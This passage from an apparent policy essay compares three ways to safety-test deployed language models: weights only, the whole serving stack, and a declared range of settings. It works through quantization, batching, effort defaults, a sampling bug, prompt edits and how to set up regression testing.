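People use a model only through a service, so any harm to them comes through that service. Kadadekar argues for "exact-stack validation", which means testing refusals under the serving conditions that users will get, and reporting rare changes separately from the average. In this view, testers can no longer treat batching as an irrelevant detail once experiments have shown that it can change a refusal.

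Kadadekar would check quantization first, then batching, then which kinds of requests share a batch. OpenAI takes a related position on capability evaluations, which it wants to match the settings in ChatGPT and Codex.

Testing the whole stack can also show that a deployed model is safer than tests of its weights alone would suggest. An assessor who ignored the system prompt on claude.ai would overstate how often users there get bad answers from Mythos 5.1. Someone who tested only Fable 5's weights would miss the classifiers that intercept dangerous requests.

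But a large service has many stacks. Suppose a provider runs a model on three kinds of chip, with two number formats, five effort levels and four client programs. That makes 3 × 2 × 5 × 4 = 120 combinations, not counting customers' system prompts. The provider can test the most common combinations thoroughly and sample the rest. Outsiders usually can't see which combination handled their request, so their result for "the stack" may describe only one server on the day they tested it.

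### The case for a declared range

A developer could instead assess the weights together with a published range of settings, and state which changes will lead to new tests. The FDA's advance plans are the closest working model. ARC Prize does something similar on a small scale by publishing scores for two labeled setups. A declaration for a chatbot might look like this:

| Part of the stack | Range tested | Event that requires a new test |
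|---|---|---|
| Weights | One file, identified by its hash | Any new file |
| Number formats | 16-bit, and one named 8-bit method | Another format for weights, activations or cache |
| Batch size | 1 to 256 requests | New kernels or a new engine version |
| Sampling | Temperature 0 to 1, top-p 0.9 to 1 | New sampling code |
| Effort | Every level users can choose | A new level, or a changed default |
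| Prompt and client | One published version | Any edit to what the model receives |

This approach keeps the advantages of assessing a fixed object while accounting for how settings change its behavior. If a host advertises the tested 8-bit format but serves a 4-bit copy, it has broken a specific promise, and a customer with the public weights can test for that. An open-model developer could publish the same table as advice, and a host that stayed within the listed settings could reuse the results.

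A developer has to test combinations of settings, particularly those that affect the same resource, because varying one setting at a time can miss much lower scores. Effort and retained reasoning, for example, both determine how much thinking the model can draw on. If a developer had tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at every effort level in the adapted setup, but only at maximum effort in the standard setup, the lowest score would have been 62.7%. At low effort in the standard setup, the model scored 17.5%.

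A company that sets its own range can make it lenient, either by declaring wide limits after little testing or by setting a trigger so high that no change ever reaches it. SB 53 allows this by letting large developers decide what counts as a substantial change. Under the FDA's system, a regulator has to accept the plan before the manufacturer can rely on it.

### Five changes under each approach

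The differences are easiest to see in particular cases. The table shows what each approach would require if a developer followed it strictly.

| Change | Weights only | Whole stack | Declared range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches that vary with traffic | No new test | Tests under realistic traffic | One set of tests at several batch sizes |
| Quantization | A new test if the file changes | A new test of each served copy | A new test for an unlisted format |
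| A new effort default | No new test | A new test at the new default | A check of results for that level |
| The top-k bug | No new test | A test of the affected servers | A direct test of the new sampling code |
| One added prompt line | No new test | A new test of the product | A short comparison with the old prompt |

Traffic-dependent batching causes the least trouble for a weights assessment. Kadadekar's corrected estimate was that batching changed about 0.16% of safety results in three small models, so ignoring it would seldom change an overall verdict. It is a bigger problem for a strict stack assessment, because the exact batch used in the test will never recur. Testing several batch sizes gives a reasonable estimate of how often answers change. Testing only the smallest and largest might not, because answers don't necessarily change more often as batches grow. An operator can also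 remove the variable by using a batch-invariant mode, if one works for that model.

A hash of the weights file doesn't show how much quantization changes a model's behavior, and it can miss quantization entirely. Rewriting the weights in 4 bits produces a different file, so a strict weights assessment would require new tests. But the hash changes both for an 8-bit copy that keeps nearly all its refusals and for a GPTQ copy that loses 68 points. Compressing only the KV cache to 4 bits leaves the file unchanged, yet Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90% of its refusals that way. A host can also load the original file and round the weights in memory, which leaves the hash unchanged too. Both a stack assessment and a declared range would cover these cases, as long as someone reports or measures the format in use.

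Changing the default effort level leaves an assessment of the weights formally valid but changes what users experience. In the gpt-oss-120b tests with scattered harmful requests, moving everyone from high to medium effort would raise the average share of unsafe answers from 19.6% to 35.4%. A developer that had already tested both levels wouldn't need to repeat the tests, but it would still have to decide whether the medium result is acceptable now that most people will get it. A declared range should therefore include a pass mark for each level, because an average over levels depends on how many people use each one.

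No assessment done before the faulty code went into service in late August 2025 could have found the top-k bug. Even afterward, a weights test on a correct reference server would have missed it. Testing the whole stack could have caught it, but only on TPU servers and with the batch sizes that triggered it. A declared range helps here mainly because engineers know when they introduce new sampling code, so they can test it then. The appropriate test is to feed the sampler known probabilities and check that the best token survives, at many batch sizes and with the same compiled program that users get. That test might have found the fault before release, whereas a retest of refusals could easily have missed it.

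The approaches differ most clearly when a line is added to a prompt. Anthropic's limit on the length of Claude Code's messages lowered one test result by 3%, and a few lines in Grok's instructions preceded a stream of antisemitic posts. A developer can test the prompts it writes for its own products, but it can't test every prompt that customers might write, which is a fair argument for assessing only the weights. Under a declared range, Claude Code's prompt would be a tested part of the product, and an API customer's prompt would be the customer's responsibility. The developer could help by publishing how the model behaves with no system prompt, as Anthropic partly did for Mythos 5.1 by comparing results with and without the claude.ai instructions.

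### Keeping up with frequent changes

The most practical objection to assessing more than the weights is that the stack changes too often. Claude Code averaged more than one new version number a day in mid-2026, and a full safety assessment can take weeks. If every release needed one, the developer would either stop improving its software or stop doing the assessments properly.

Most changes don't need a full assessment. A model developer can sort changes by what they could affect, as the FDA's questions do. New button colors in an app need no model test because they don't alter the text that the model receives. An edit to the system prompt does alter that text, so it calls for a short comparison of the old and new versions on the same questions. The developer can reserve the long, expensive tests for new weights and for changes that fail the short comparison. Anthropic has adopted part of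 this approach by promising to test every edit to Claude Code's prompt.

Frequent testing does produce more false alarms. With one release a day and a 5% false-alarm rate, harmless updates would set off about 18 alarms a year, and engineers might start to ignore the alarms. Lowering the rate to 0.1% would leave about one false alarm every three years. In the earlier formula for paired tests, this replaces 1.96 with 3.29. If 10% of results change in either direction, detecting a 3-point drop then takes about 1,900 questions instead of 870. The computing cost roughly doubles, but a large provider can afford that for a short automated test, and it is much less than the cost of repeating a trial with human experts.

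Small losses can also add up. A test that reliably detects a 3-point drop will usually pass an update that costs 0.3 points. After 20 such updates the model would be 6 points worse, even though each update looked harmless compared with the version before it. The FDA avoids this problem by comparing with the last cleared version. A model developer can likewise keep the assessed stack runnable and compare each new release with it, as well as with the previous day's stack.

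Tests triggered by planned changes don't catch changes that the developer doesn't know it has made. They would have missed the routing error, which began without anyone intending to alter Sonnet 4's answers. A declared range therefore needs continuous measurement on the servers that customers use, as well as tests before release. If those measurements fall outside the published limits, the developer has grounds to withdraw a recent change even before finding the cause.
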